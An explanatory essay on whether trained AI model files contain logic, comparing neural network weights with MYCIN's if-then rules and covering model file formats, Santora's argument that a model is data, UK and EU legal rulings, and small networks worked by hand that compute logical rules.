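# Does a trained model file contain logic? Learned weights and stored rules compared

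## What is in a model file and what is in a file of rules

A trained AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is stored as one or more files of mostly numbers, from millions for a small model to many billions for a large one. These files contain almost no statements of the form "if this, then that". Some people conclude that the files contain no logical process and that any logic is in the software that runs them. Others reply that the numbers can carry out conditionals, and even whole algorithms, when the software applies them to an input. The disagreement is partly about what it means to contain a rule and partly about facts that researchers can test by examining trained networks. The expert system, an older kind of AI program, is a useful comparison because its builders wrote its knowledge as if-then rules and stored those rules as data too.

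### A network of one unit

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers, and its smallest working part is the unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and usually applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The multipliers and biases are the network's weights, and their values are set during training. The architecture is the fixed plan of operations that uses the weights. It specifies how many units there are, which units feed into which, and what function follows each sum.

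Take a network with two inputs and a single unit, with multipliers 0.5 and −1, a bias of 0.75, and ReLU at the end:

output = max(0, 0.5 × first input − 1 × second input + 0.75)

For the inputs 3 and 2, the sum is 1.5 − 2 + 0.75 = 0.25. This is positive, so ReLU does not change it and the output is 0.25. For the inputs 1 and 2, the sum is 0.5 − 2 + 0.75 = −0.75, which is negative, so the output is 0. Each calculation is a forward pass, one run of an input through all the layers to an output. A large language model does the same sort of arithmetic, with some other operations and far more weights.

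Training is the procedure that finds the weights. Suppose the correct answer for the inputs 3 and 2 is 1. The unit's output of 0.25 is then 0.75 too low. A training program calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it a little that way. With a standard measure of error (half the squared difference) and a step size of 0.01, each multiplier changes by 0.01 × 0.75 × its input, and the bias by 0.01 × 0.75. The multipliers become 0.5225 and −0.985, and the bias becomes 0.7575. A new forward pass on the same inputs gives 0.355, which is closer but still wrong. Real training repeats this step a great many times over many examples, and some training raises a reward instead of reducing an error. The developers choose the architecture, the examples and the step size, but the training program calculates the individual weights, such as 0.5225.

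When training ends, the developers save the weights in a file. To use them, you need an inference engine, software that loads the file and applies it to an input. The little network above computes two products, a sum and a ReLU, and either the file or the engine has to specify these operations.

### What the common formats hold

Control flow is the set of branches, loops and calls that determine which step a program takes next. Santora writes in *Is an AI Model Software?* that a model file contains no control flow. According to their public specifications, some common model file formats allow it and others do not.

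The *safetensors* format, from the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, comes closest to a bare list of numbers. The first eight bytes give the length of a plain-text header, which lists each array of numbers by name, with its number type, its shape, and the positions where its data begin and end. The rest of the file is the data. The one-unit network would need two header entries, one for the pair of multipliers and one for the bias, followed by six bytes of data at two bytes per number. The file would not record that the unit multiplies, adds or applies ReLU.

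The header may also carry free text as metadata. Its entries must account for every byte of the data, which leaves no gap where someone could hide a second file. Hugging Face compares safetensors with rival formats on seven features, and safetensors lacks only one, the ability to save custom code. The claim that there is "no control flow in the file" is therefore true of safetensors.

GGUF, a format for running models with the ggml library and related engines, is a less clear case. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, describes a short header, a list of named settings, a list of arrays, and the arrays themselves. The settings include the number of layers and the vocabulary of text pieces that the model works with. One required setting names the architecture in a single word, such as "llama" or "gpt2", without describing it. An engine without its own llama code can read every number in a llama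 file and still be unable to run a forward pass. The specification discusses putting the computation itself into the file, but only as a future extension.

Many GGUF files contain if-statements, but these are separate from the network's arithmetic. A chat model requires a conversation in a particular layout, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. One of the file's settings can hold a chat template that produces this layout, written in Jinja, a small language with conditionals and loops. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* notes that templates get complicated when they have to handle reasoning passages, descriptions of tools, the results of tool calls, and images or sound. A typical conditional amounts to "if the application has supplied tools, insert their descriptions here". The engine runs the template before the forward pass, and the network receives only the resulting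 text. A user can replace the template without changing the weights.

Files ending in .pt and .pth come from PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training networks. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes the usual file as a ZIP archive containing a folder of arrays and an entry in Python's "pickle" format that records how the arrays fit together. A pickle is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. The instructions include no tests or loops, but they can import and call a Python function, which can do anything a program can do. Python's documentation therefore warns that a malicious pickle can execute arbitrary code when someone loads it.

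PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to developers, cites a case in which an intern at the technology company ByteDance attacked training runs by planting code in saved models. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used a restricted loader by default, which accepts only arrays and a few other simple types. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, describes a flaw in this loader that let a crafted file corrupt memory and perhaps run code. Loading a .pth file can therefore run planted code, but in an ordinary file the pickle instructions finish running once the arrays are back in memory, before the first forward pass.

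An example in PyTorch's documentation shows how little of a network a model file may hold. The network has four inputs, a layer of two units, a ReLU, and a final layer of one unit. The documentation recommends saving only the "state dict", which for this network consists of four named arrays with thirteen numbers in all. The order of the steps, including the ReLU, is in a Python method named `forward`, and the user needs that code separately. If someone removed the ReLU from that method, the same thirteen numbers would still load without an error, but the network would compute a different function.

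PyTorch can also save the code along with the numbers, and the file may well then contain a conditional. The documentation gives a variant of the same network with one added line: if the input has more than one dimension, return zero. A developer can save this variant in two ways. Tracing runs the network once on a sample input and records the operations that occur. The sample does not trigger the added line, so the file leaves it out. Scripting translates the code itself, so the file includes the if-statement. Even if the two files hold exactly the same weights, the traced copy returns two ordinary outputs for an input with two rows, while the scripted copy returns zero.

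ONNX, an open format for moving models between programs, normally stores the whole computation in the file. Its specification describes a graph, an ordered list of nodes. Each node applies a named operator to named inputs and passes on the result. The one-unit network would need three nodes: a multiplication, an addition and a ReLU. An engine that implements the standard operators can run the file without code specific to the model's architecture.

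Two of those operators, ONNX's *If* and *Loop*, provide control flow. *If* contains two smaller graphs and runs one or the other depending on a single true-or-false value, while *Loop* runs a smaller graph once per iteration. An ONNX file that uses either operator therefore contains control flow.

The file's conditionals normally come from people rather than from training. A person wrote the chat template and the line that returns zero, and the branches of an If node normally come from a developer's code by way of a conversion tool. Training changes numbers, which ONNX generally keeps in a list apart from the nodes, and developers can move large arrays into a separate file. Trained weights can influence which branch an If node takes when the condition depends on a value the network computes, but both branches existed before training began.

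Decision trees, which are not neural networks, are an exception. They can be saved in ONNX-ML, a variant of the format that also covers other kinds of machine learning. The training procedure chooses a tree's tests, so a saved tree contains learned if-then statements that anyone can read. For a neural network, whether the file contains an if-statement doesn't show what training put there.

### A stored rule in MYCIN

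A file of rules consists mainly of conditionals. The standard example is MYCIN, an expert system that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes the two main parts of such a system as a knowledge base, which for MYCIN consists mostly of if-then rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. MYCIN's rules are production rules. As *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI* defines such rules, the system evaluates one side of a rule against its data and, if that succeeds, performs the action on the other side.

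van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints one of them, RULE036. In English, it concludes that an organism is probably of the genus *Bacteroides* if three things hold: the organism is Gram-negative (a standard laboratory stain gives a negative result), it is rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen. Inside the system the rule is an expression in the programming language LISP. The first condition, for example, reads `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`, where `CNTXT` stands for whichever organism is under consideration. The rule also carries a number, 0.6, for the strength of the evidence on a scale from −1 to 1.

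The engine works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it fetches the rules whose conclusions concern identity and tries them in turn. If a condition needs a fact not yet in the patient's record, finding that fact becomes a new goal, and the engine looks for rules that could establish it. If the rules cannot establish it, the program prompts the physician for it.

The engine uses numbers at each step. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe works through a similar rule whose three conditions hold with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The engine treats a condition as false if its certainty is 0.2 or less, and otherwise keeps the lowest value, here 0.6. The strength of the conclusion depends on that 0.6 and on the 0.8 that a medical expert attached to the rule. Stored rules can therefore include numbers and degrees of certainty, so the presence of numbers does not distinguish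 a neural network from a set of rules.

Stored rules and model weights both need an engine. Shortliffe describes MYCIN's rules as stored data structures, and without the engine they do nothing, like a safetensors file. But LISP does not separate programs from data, so a MYCIN rule is also executable code. Van Melle remarks that evaluating one takes little more than LISP's standard function for running an expression. MYCIN's designers chose LISP partly because they wanted to use the rules as parts of the program and also inspect and edit them as data. If anything, then, a rule is closer to a program than an array of weights is. Still, if a model file contains no logic because it is data for another program to apply, it is hard to explain why a knowledge base of rules does contain logic.

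The two kinds of file differ more clearly in how their contents were produced and in what a reader can do with them. For each MYCIN rule, an expert stated a piece of medical knowledge in English and a programmer translated it into LISP. The rules are numbered, and the team could add, delete or change one without much effect on the rest. The collection grew from 200 rules to almost 500 by 1978. The program could also search its own rules, and a physician who typed WHY in reply to a question saw the rule that the engine was evaluating. A safetensors header, by contrast, names only whole arrays, and nothing in the format marks any weight or group of weights as being about *Bacteroides*.

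A door alarm could run on a rule of the same type: if the door is open and the person is not authorised, sound the alarm. As an entry in a rule file it might look like this:

```
RULE 7
IF    door = open
AND   authorised = no
THEN  sound alarm
```

A sensor on the door and a badge reader supply the two values. The engine looks up the entry, compares both values with the conditions, and sounds the alarm only if both match. When an employee with a valid badge holds the door open, the second condition fails and the engine moves on to the next rule. To make the alarm sound for any unauthorised person, whether the door is open or closed, someone opens the file, finds rule 7 and deletes the condition about the door.

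## The argument that a model file contains no logic, and how the courts answered it

Ben Santora, who describes himself as an engineering technician and not a software developer, gave the argument against logic in model files an unusually explicit form. He asked in January 2026 whether a language model is software. Santora (2026), in *Is an AI Model Technically Defined as Software?*, took up the question again in April because courts and regulators would need an answer for export controls, copyright claims and product liability. He concluded both times that a model is data and contains no executable logic. His reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

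1. Logic, in the sense that matters for software, is a sequence of instructions with control flow that a processor can execute.
2. A model file contains no control flow.
3. A processor cannot run a model file.
4. The procedure that turns an input into an output is in the inference engine, and the file only supplies values for it.
5. If someone changes the engine and leaves the file alone, the system performs differently, so the executable logic must be in the engine.

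Therefore, a model file contains no logic.

Santora's conclusion includes the word "executable", which makes the argument much stronger. Nobody disputes that a safetensors file does nothing until an engine loads it. The broader claim, that the file holds no logical process, depends mostly on premise 1. If logic is control flow by definition, a file without control flow has no logic, and the remaining premises add little.

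### Does logic require control flow?

The definition in premise 1 drew the sharpest objection from readers. Peter Koves, commenting on Santora's January post, wrote that logic programs and programs in SQL, XSLT and Haskell have no branches, loops, calls or returns, and asked whether none of them were software. His list is uneven. Haskell has if-expressions and function calls, and XSLT, a language for converting documents from one layout to another, has its own "if" and "for-each". SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is a better example. Another reader, Doug Wilson, supplied a typical query:

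```
SELECT * FROM ORDERS WHERE Total > 100
```

A database query for every order worth more than 100 contains no branch and no loop. The database system determines whether to read the orders one by one or use an index, and it makes the comparisons. But the query contains a condition, and an order worth 90 fails it whichever method the system uses.

Wilson sided with Santora, answering that a query is an expression in a language and that the database system is the software. This position is consistent, but by the same standard a MYCIN rule is not logic either. The absence of logic from a model file would then no longer distinguish a neural network from a list of if-then rules.

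Santora did not pursue the point, saying he could not debate language theory. He later said he had wanted to know whether treating models as ordinary software leads people to wrong assumptions. His definition works well enough for that purpose.

Premise 2, that the file has no control flow, is true of some formats but not others. Santora relies mostly on safetensors, for which it is true. In April he argued that the format's designers had treated the model as inert data because they deliberately kept executable code out. But they did this to stop an attacker's code from running when someone opens a file, which doesn't settle what the numbers encode.

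A safetensors file could store Rule 7, for instance, as the array [1, 0, 1], meaning "door open", "not authorised" and "sound alarm". A few lines of engine code could compare the first two numbers with the readings from the door sensor and the badge reader, and use the third to choose the action. The file would be valid safetensors with no control flow in it, and the alarm would behave as before. Adding another row would add another rule. A file can therefore hold rules without containing control flow, so the lack of control flow in a model file doesn't prove that its weights hold no rules. The example doesn't prove that they do, though, because nobody assigns trained weights a code of this kind.

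In premise 3, Santora writes that a CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor, cannot interpret a GGUF file, and that a user cannot mark the file as executable and launch it. Koves corrected him on launching. Windows can associate any file type with a program that opens it, and Linux lets an administrator register an interpreter for a file type, after which such files start like any other command. An engine still interprets the file in the background, so Santora's main point holds.

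Like a model file, much of what programmers write needs another program to run it. A processor cannot run the text of a Python script directly. It runs the Python interpreter, which reads the script. Santora's definition of software allows for this by including "interpreted source" alongside machine code, so needing another program cannot disqualify a model file.

In April, Santora argued more narrowly that weights have no "instruction semantics", meaning that they contain no operation codes, memory addressing or execution context. This separates weights from machine code, but a line of Python also has no operation codes or memory addresses until other software translates it, and an SQL query doesn't even fix the order of the steps. Statements in a Python script do name operations, such as comparisons, while nothing in an array of weights does. That difference makes the script far easier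 to read, but it doesn't settle whether the weights carry out comparisons once an engine applies them.

Premise 4 is that the procedure is in the engine. Santora writes that the weights describe "what values to use, not how to compute them". When a reader, Luis Eduardo Colon, suggested calling a model a parameterized algorithm, Santora answered that a model is only a set of parameters for a fixed algorithm, and that the engine controls all ordering, looping and execution.

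Much of this is true. An engine multiplies, adds and applies ReLU in the order set by the architecture, whatever the weights are. It performs the same operations for a model that translates French as for a model of identical architecture that completes computer code, so those operations cannot be the reason one translates and the other writes code. The Python interpreter likewise runs the same main loop for a tax calculation and a chess program, and that loop does not contain the rules of chess.

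Koves compared the dispute to a question about Turing machines. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer, described by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1936, with a fixed table of steps and a tape of symbols. Turing showed that a single machine with a single table can imitate every other Turing machine if its tape starts with a description of that machine. The tape then holds the instructions for a particular task, although the machine reads them as data. The comparison with a network is limited because a tape can describe a program that runs for any number of steps, whereas a network's architecture fixes the number of layers in a forward pass. The weights can only select among the computations that the architecture allows.

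### Changing the engine and changing the weights

In April Santora called premise 5 his strongest test. A tester uses a checksum, a short code calculated from all of a file's bytes, to confirm that the model file stays the same while its surroundings change. The tester can run the model with llama.cpp, another inference engine, instead of PyTorch, move it from a graphics processor to a CPU, have the processor use different instructions, or quantize the model, which means representing each weight with fewer bits. Santora writes that speed, memory use and even numerical results can then shift by orders of magnitude, although the model is identical. Since only the executable logic changed, he infers that the model contains none.

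A Python script would fail the same test. Running a script with PyPy instead of the standard Python interpreter often makes it several times faster and changes how much memory it uses, but the script's checksum stays the same. Santora's reasoning would make the script data, because it contributed nothing to the change, yet his definition makes it software. The test changes only the engine, so it can show that the engine affects performance but not whether the file also contains logic.

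In January Santora remarked that two engines can load the same model and produce identical results with completely different execution strategies. The results must therefore depend on what both setups share, which is the weights and the architecture. Engines do add numbers in different orders and round them differently, which causes small numerical differences and may occasionally lead a chatbot to choose another word. These differences don't show that the model file lacks logic, since two spreadsheet programs can disagree in the last decimal place for the same reason while using the same formulas.

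Quantization changes the weights themselves, so it does not belong on Santora's list. The one-unit network described earlier had weights of 0.5225, −0.985 and 0.7575 after one step of training. Four bits can distinguish sixteen values, such as the quarters from −2 to 1.75. Rounding to the nearest quarter turns the weights into 0.5, −1 and 0.75. The output for the inputs 3 and 2 then falls from 0.355 to 0.25, the same as before the training step. Developers usually save quantized weights as a new file with a new checksum. An engine can also round the weights while loading the original file, which leaves the file on disk unchanged. The forward pass still uses the rounded weights, and they cause the different output.

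The reverse test, which keeps the engine and changes the weights, is more informative. With its original weights, the one-unit network responds to the inputs 3 and 2 but not to 1 and 2. With the sign of each weight reversed and the engine's code unchanged, it gives zero for 3 and 2 and 0.75 for 1 and 2. A reader who signs as CapeStart made the same point about full-sized models and compared weights to firmware, the software built into a device. Santora agreed that swapping weights can dramatically change a system's behaviour without any change to the surrounding software.

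This test also has a limit. Suppose a tax program reads the tax rate from a file. Changing the rate from 0.2 to 0.25 changes every answer, but few people would say that the number 0.25 contains the logic of the tax. The reverse test shows that weights determine which outputs go with which inputs. They might do this through something like rules or the steps of an algorithm, or they might be the adjustable constants of one enormous formula with no such structure. To find out, researchers have to examine what the parts of a trained network do during a forward pass, which neither swap involves.

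Santora has conceded much of this. He later added a note to his January post saying that someone could argue the weights are the logic in another form, since they can replace the if/else branches of ordinary software. In April he wrote that weights do encode something that functions like logic. One of his examples is the mixture-of-experts model, a network with several alternative blocks called experts. A set of trained weights scores the experts for each piece of text, and the engine runs only those with the highest scores. Santora calls this functionally conditional execution.

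He still denies that the model is software, because the routing happens only when an engine evaluates the weights against an input. His remaining claim is that the model cannot run by itself. A person can accept that and still believe that the weights contain conditionals.

### Software that nobody wrote

David Manheim uses a similar slogan in *AI Is Not Software*, an essay about the AI of 2024, but he focuses more on how a file was made than on what it contains. People make software, he writes, by deciding what they want a computer to do and then writing instructions that others can understand. When the program fails, someone with the source code can find the cause in the instructions and correct them.

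By contrast, a training algorithm "grows" a language model, and no human chose the model's numbers directly or has even seen them. Nobody wrote a specification of what the model should and should not do, so developers often test it on benchmarks made for humans. To change its behaviour, they train it further or reword their requests rather than edit a faulty line.

Several readers accepted these facts but rejected the title. One wrote that an AI system is software in roughly the way that a human being is chemistry, which is correct but seldom helps anyone understand what the system does. Manheim replied that this was part of what he had meant. Another reader thought it more accurate to say that some common beliefs about software are not true of all software. Manheim's advice, not to expect a model to fail or be repaired like a payroll program, holds under either wording.

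A grown model can still contain rules, as a trained decision tree does. Manheim makes one claim about what happens inside a language model when he explains the nickname "stochastic parrot" as meaning that the model is copying what was in its training data and not running a program. The model's origin cannot establish that claim.

*Aren't AIs "just math"?*, a web page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on the dangers of AI, also describes AIs as grown but draws a different conclusion. It argues that multiplying, adding and taking maximums can represent things that have nothing to do with mathematics, much as ones and zeros can encode a picture of a flower. People do not yet understand how most of this works in a large network, but the page points out that this doesn't show there is nothing to understand.

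### Emotional Perception AI in the UK courts

When Santora predicted in April 2026 that courts would have to decide such questions, the UK Supreme Court had already decided one. The company Emotional Perception AI had applied for a patent on a system that recommends music and other media with a similar emotional effect. The system starts from pairs of tracks with written descriptions, such as "happy" or "relaxing". One neural network turns the descriptions into positions in a mathematical space, where similar descriptions lie close together. A second network analyses measurable properties of the tracks, such as speed and loudness. Training adjusts the second network's weights until the distances between its outputs match the distances between the descriptions. The trained network can then analyse a track that has no description, and the system recommends tracks whose outputs are close to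 that track's output.

The Patents Act 1977 excludes "a program for a computer" from patents, but only to the extent that an application relates to a program "as such". The company therefore had a commercial reason to argue that a neural network is not a program. The Comptroller-General of Patents, who heads the UK patent office, argued that it is one. A hearing officer at the office refused the application in June 2022, and the company appealed to the High Court.

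Sir Anthony Mann ruled for the company in November 2023. He started with a network built in hardware, with physical components for the units and wires for the connections. He understood the Comptroller to have conceded that such hardware is a computer with no program. In his view, it has no program because the trained network works by what it has learned for itself, rather than by following instructions that a human laid down in advance. He reasoned that an ordinary computer emulating the hardware does the same thing in substance, so the emulation is not a program either, whatever software runs underneath it. Mann accepted that training involves a program, but regarded that program as a subsidiary part of the invention.

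*Emotionally Yours*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the ruling, objects to this narrow idea of programming. It argues that training is a series of automatic steps that a computer executes because people programmed it to, and that producing a trained network instead of conventional code makes no difference. The patent office nevertheless told its examiners to stop objecting to neural networks on the ground that they are computer programs.

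The Comptroller appealed, and the company's lawyers now argued that a program is a series of logical if-then statements, which a human programmer defines and which fix exactly what the computer does. The programmer has to understand the problem to write them. Networks, they said, are useful for problems that nobody understands well enough to do this, and even after training it is normally impossible to tell how a network reaches its answers. Lord Justice Birss sets out their case in paragraph 58 of the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks v Emotional Perception AI Limited* (2024).

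Santora's position is slightly different. The company's lawyers wrote that the solution is embedded in the network's links, nodes, weights and biases. They did not place it in an engine outside the network, and they denied only that something embedded in this way is a program.

Birss replied in paragraphs 59 to 70, and the other two judges agreed with him. He defined a computer as a machine that processes information, and a program as the set of instructions that makes it do so in a particular way. He then rejected the company's further conditions. A program does not need a human author, because ordinary computers run machine code, which a compiler generates and which people find hard to understand. The difficulty of the problem is irrelevant. It also does not matter that the weights came from training, because the law does not distinguish between programs by how they were created, or whether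 anyone can change the program afterwards, because the chip in a payment card has a program that nobody can change.

In paragraph 68, Birss applied what amounts to the reverse of Santora's test to the weights. He reasoned that a different set of weights will cause the same machine to process information differently, so the weights are a set of instructions. He held that it does not matter that they lack a logical series of if-then statements or that they work largely in parallel. He did describe a single unit in conditional terms, saying that its weights cause it to produce an output of a given type if its inputs are of a given type. In paragraph 15, he had explained that the owner of an untrained network can skip training and copy in the weights from another network with the same layout, which is much like installing a program.

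The tax rate example is also a problem for this reasoning. A number that changes how a machine processes information is not obviously an instruction, and under such a wide definition of a computer, many settings would count as programs. The Court of Appeal restored the refusal of the patent because the judges saw nothing technical in a better song recommendation, and the company appealed again.

In the Supreme Court, the company argued that a computer must have a CPU that receives and executes a sequence of logical instructions. According to NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026), the company maintained that a network has no such instructions stored or executed anywhere, even when a conventional computer runs it. Since a conventional computer does execute instructions, the company presumably meant that these belong to the underlying software and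 not to the network. This argument is close to Santora's premise 4.

The justices ruled unanimously on 11 February 2026. They agreed that "a machine which processes information" was too broad a definition of a computer, since it would cover a smoke detector, a basic oven and an old-fashioned jukebox. A computer has to perform computations, but it doesn't need a CPU. Corcoran explains in *UK Assessment of Computer Implemented Inventions moves closer to EPO Practice* (2026) that the justices did not want to tie the European Patent Convention, the treaty behind the UK statute, to one technology, and that they had analogue and quantum computers in mind.

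The courts widened the meaning of "program". The UK Supreme Court's summary of its ruling, *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), defines a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to produce desired manipulations of data. The UK Intellectual Property Office has since passed the details on to its examiners in *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026). A program need not be a sequence of "if X then Y" operations, and it makes no difference whether a person or a computer produced the instructions. The instructions must determine the results, but nobody has to be able to foresee those results.

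The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court disagreed about what the program is. The Court of Appeal said it was the weights, including the biases. The Supreme Court treated an artificial neural network (ANN) as an abstract model that different kinds of hardware can embody. In its view, the instructions include the weights, the number of layers and units, the connections between them, and the function that each unit applies. "The ANN as a whole is a computer program," the justices wrote, in a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Legal test for assessing AI patentability clarified in the UK*.

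Neither court was considering file formats, but their reasoning leads to different conclusions about a safetensors file for the one-unit network. Under the Court of Appeal's reasoning, the three numbers in the file are the program. Under the Supreme Court's, they are only part of it, because the program also includes the multiplication, the addition and the ReLU, which the engine supplies. The Supreme Court's reading is consistent with the correct point in premise 4, that three numbers alone do not specify a computation. But under that reading the weights are part of the instructions, whereas Santora regards them as values for an algorithm that lies elsewhere.

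Although the justices held that a network is a program, they allowed the company's appeal. They replaced the test that UK courts had used since 2006 with the European Patent Office's approach, under which the exclusion does not apply to a claim that involves any hardware. The company's claims avoided the exclusion because they mentioned a database, a communications network and a user's device. The case went back to the patent office, where an examiner concluded in a report of 28 May 2026 that the claims lacked an inventive step, according to GJE's *Emotional Perception the story continues*. The office later refused the patent, as World IP Review reported in *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’*.

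These rulings all interpret patent law, and they do not settle the technical question. The judges were deciding what "program for a computer" means in a statute, and they wanted a meaning that would still apply as technology changed. In the Court of Appeal, Birss relied on a general account of neural networks that he did not expect to be contentious, much of it from the company's own expert. The reasoning did not require anyone to examine how the company's network identified similar songs.

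Under either court's reasoning, a network would be a program whether it had memorised its training examples or learned a general rule, because in both cases the weights help to determine how the machine manipulates data. The judges rejected the idea that instructions must look like if-then statements or have a human author. They did not need to decide what kind of process goes on in a trained network.

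### Rules and logic in EU law

In EU regulation, it does matter who wrote the rules. The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the makers and users of "AI systems", so its drafters had to distinguish these from other software. They did so partly in recital 12, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the Act's articles. Under that recital, the definition of an AI system should not cover systems that automatically execute operations using rules defined only by natural persons. The door alarm with its rule 7 would therefore fall outside the Act. The exception does not cover a trained neural network, because a training program calculated its weights. The UK judges dismissed that same fact as irrelevant, but they were deciding what an inventor can patent.

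The drafters, however, treated logic as one possible basis for AI. They named the capability to infer as a key characteristic of AI systems and mentioned two families of techniques that provide it, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The second family infers from encoded knowledge or from a symbolic representation of the task. MYCIN is hard to place under this wording. People wrote all of its rules, which suggests that it falls outside the definition, but its engine drew conclusions from encoded medical knowledge, which suggests that it falls within it.

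The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, also uses the word "logic". It gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", whatever kind of system makes the decision. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the firm had reached its assessment, and an Austrian court referred the dispute to the EU Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

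The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex mathematical formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a firm objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

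A lender that scored its customers with a neural network therefore could not meet this duty by sending them the weights, even though an expert with the weights and the architecture could recalculate every score. It might instead tell a customer that an income 300 euros a month higher would have led to approval. This if-then statement describes the network's results, and the lender could obtain it by running the network twice with different incomes, without learning anything about how the network calculates a score from an income.

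## How numbers in a network can act as if-then rules

One way to test whether weights can act as an if-then rule is to choose some by hand, run every possible input through the network, and compare the outputs with the rule's. For small rules, this takes little arithmetic.

### Threshold units

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described nerve cells as units that either fire or stay silent. A unit fires when enough of the cells that excite it have just fired, unless a cell that inhibits it has fired as well. In today's notation, firing is 1 and silence is 0, and a unit fires if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold:

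| Operation | The unit fires if |
|---|---|
| a OR b | a + b exceeds 0.5 |
| a AND b | a + b exceeds 1.5 |
| a AND NOT b | a − b exceeds 0.5 |
| NOT a | 1 − a exceeds 0.5 |

The OR and AND units differ only in their thresholds. The NOT unit must fire when its input is 0, so its sum includes a constant 1. McCulloch and Pitts proved that their nets cannot do this with ordinary inputs alone, so a NOT on its own would need an extra input that always fires. In a modern network, the bias supplies the constant.

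McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets without loops can reproduce any combination of AND, OR and NOT that is false when all its inputs are silent. One of their examples models an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin briefly, but only cold if the contact lasts longer. In their net, the "heat" unit fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The "cold" unit fires if the cold receptor fired in both of the last two steps. The net follows these conditions exactly, although it consists entirely of connections and thresholds.

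### The alarm rule as three weights

Rule 7 for the door alarm has the form "a and not b". Let the first input be 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is closed, and let the second be 1 if the person is authorised and 0 if not. A single ReLU unit with multipliers 1 and −1 and a bias of 0 then computes

output = max(0, door − authorised)

and the siren sounds if the output is above zero. The third column of this table gives the output in all four cases, and the other columns give it for three edited versions of the weights (door multiplier, authorised multiplier, bias).

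| Door open | Authorised | 1, −1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1, 0 | 0, −1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The original weights match rule 7 in every case. Changing the second multiplier from −1 to 0 gives a different rule: if the door is open, sound the alarm, whoever is there. Someone could remove the door condition from the rule file by deleting its line, but removing it from the network takes two changes. The door's multiplier has to change to 0 and the bias to 1, because changing the multiplier alone produces an alarm that never sounds. So even with three weights, a single condition in the rule does not correspond to a single number.

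The weights 1, −1 and 0 need only the engine's usual arithmetic, whereas the array [1, 0, 1] would need specially written engine code to store rule 7.

The unit also responds to inputs that the written rule does not cover. Suppose a camera replaces the badge reader and reports 0.7 for a person who is probably an employee. With the door open, the output is 0.3 and the siren sounds. With a bias of −0.5, the siren would sound only if the camera reported less than 0.5.

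### Exclusive-or

Some rules need more than one unit. Suppose a hall light should be on when exactly one of its two switches is up. Logicians call this condition exclusive-or, or XOR. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of university course notes, describes it as the simplest yes-or-no function that a single-layer perceptron, an early kind of network, cannot compute.

The proof uses u and v for the unit's multipliers and c for its bias, and a positive sum means the light is on. With both switches down, the light should be off and the sum is c, so c must be zero or negative. With only one switch up, the light should be on, so u + c and v + c must both be positive, and so must their total, u + v + 2c. Since c is not positive, subtracting it from that total cannot make the total smaller, so u + v + c is positive too. But u + v + c is the sum with both switches up, when the light should be off.

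Two ReLU units solve the problem:

output = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

With both switches down, both units give 0 and the output is 0. With one switch up, the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the output is 1. With both up, the first gives 2 and the second gives 1, so the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. Cinar and Gaussier (2017) present this network in their lecture slides and credit it to the textbook *Deep Learning*. If someone changes the weight of −2 to −1, the output with both switches up becomes 1, and the network computes OR instead of XOR.

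The same approach works for any rule about a limited number of yes-or-no inputs. A separate unit can detect each combination of inputs for which the answer is yes, and a final unit can combine their outputs with OR. This can require many units, since twenty inputs have more than a million combinations.

### Linear formulas and decision trees

A ReLU unit is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. For a given pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, which only multiplies the inputs by constants and adds. If a and b in the hall-light network can be any numbers, there are three formulas:

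- If a + b is 0 or less, both units are off and the output is 0.
- If a + b is above 0 and at most 1, only the first unit is on and the output is a + b.
- If a + b is above 1, both units are on and the output is 2 − a − b.

These if-then statements describe the network exactly. Two units have four on-off patterns, but the fourth cannot occur here because a + b cannot be above 1 without also being above 0. In general, n units have up to 2^n patterns, and each pattern that occurs has its own region of inputs and its own formula.

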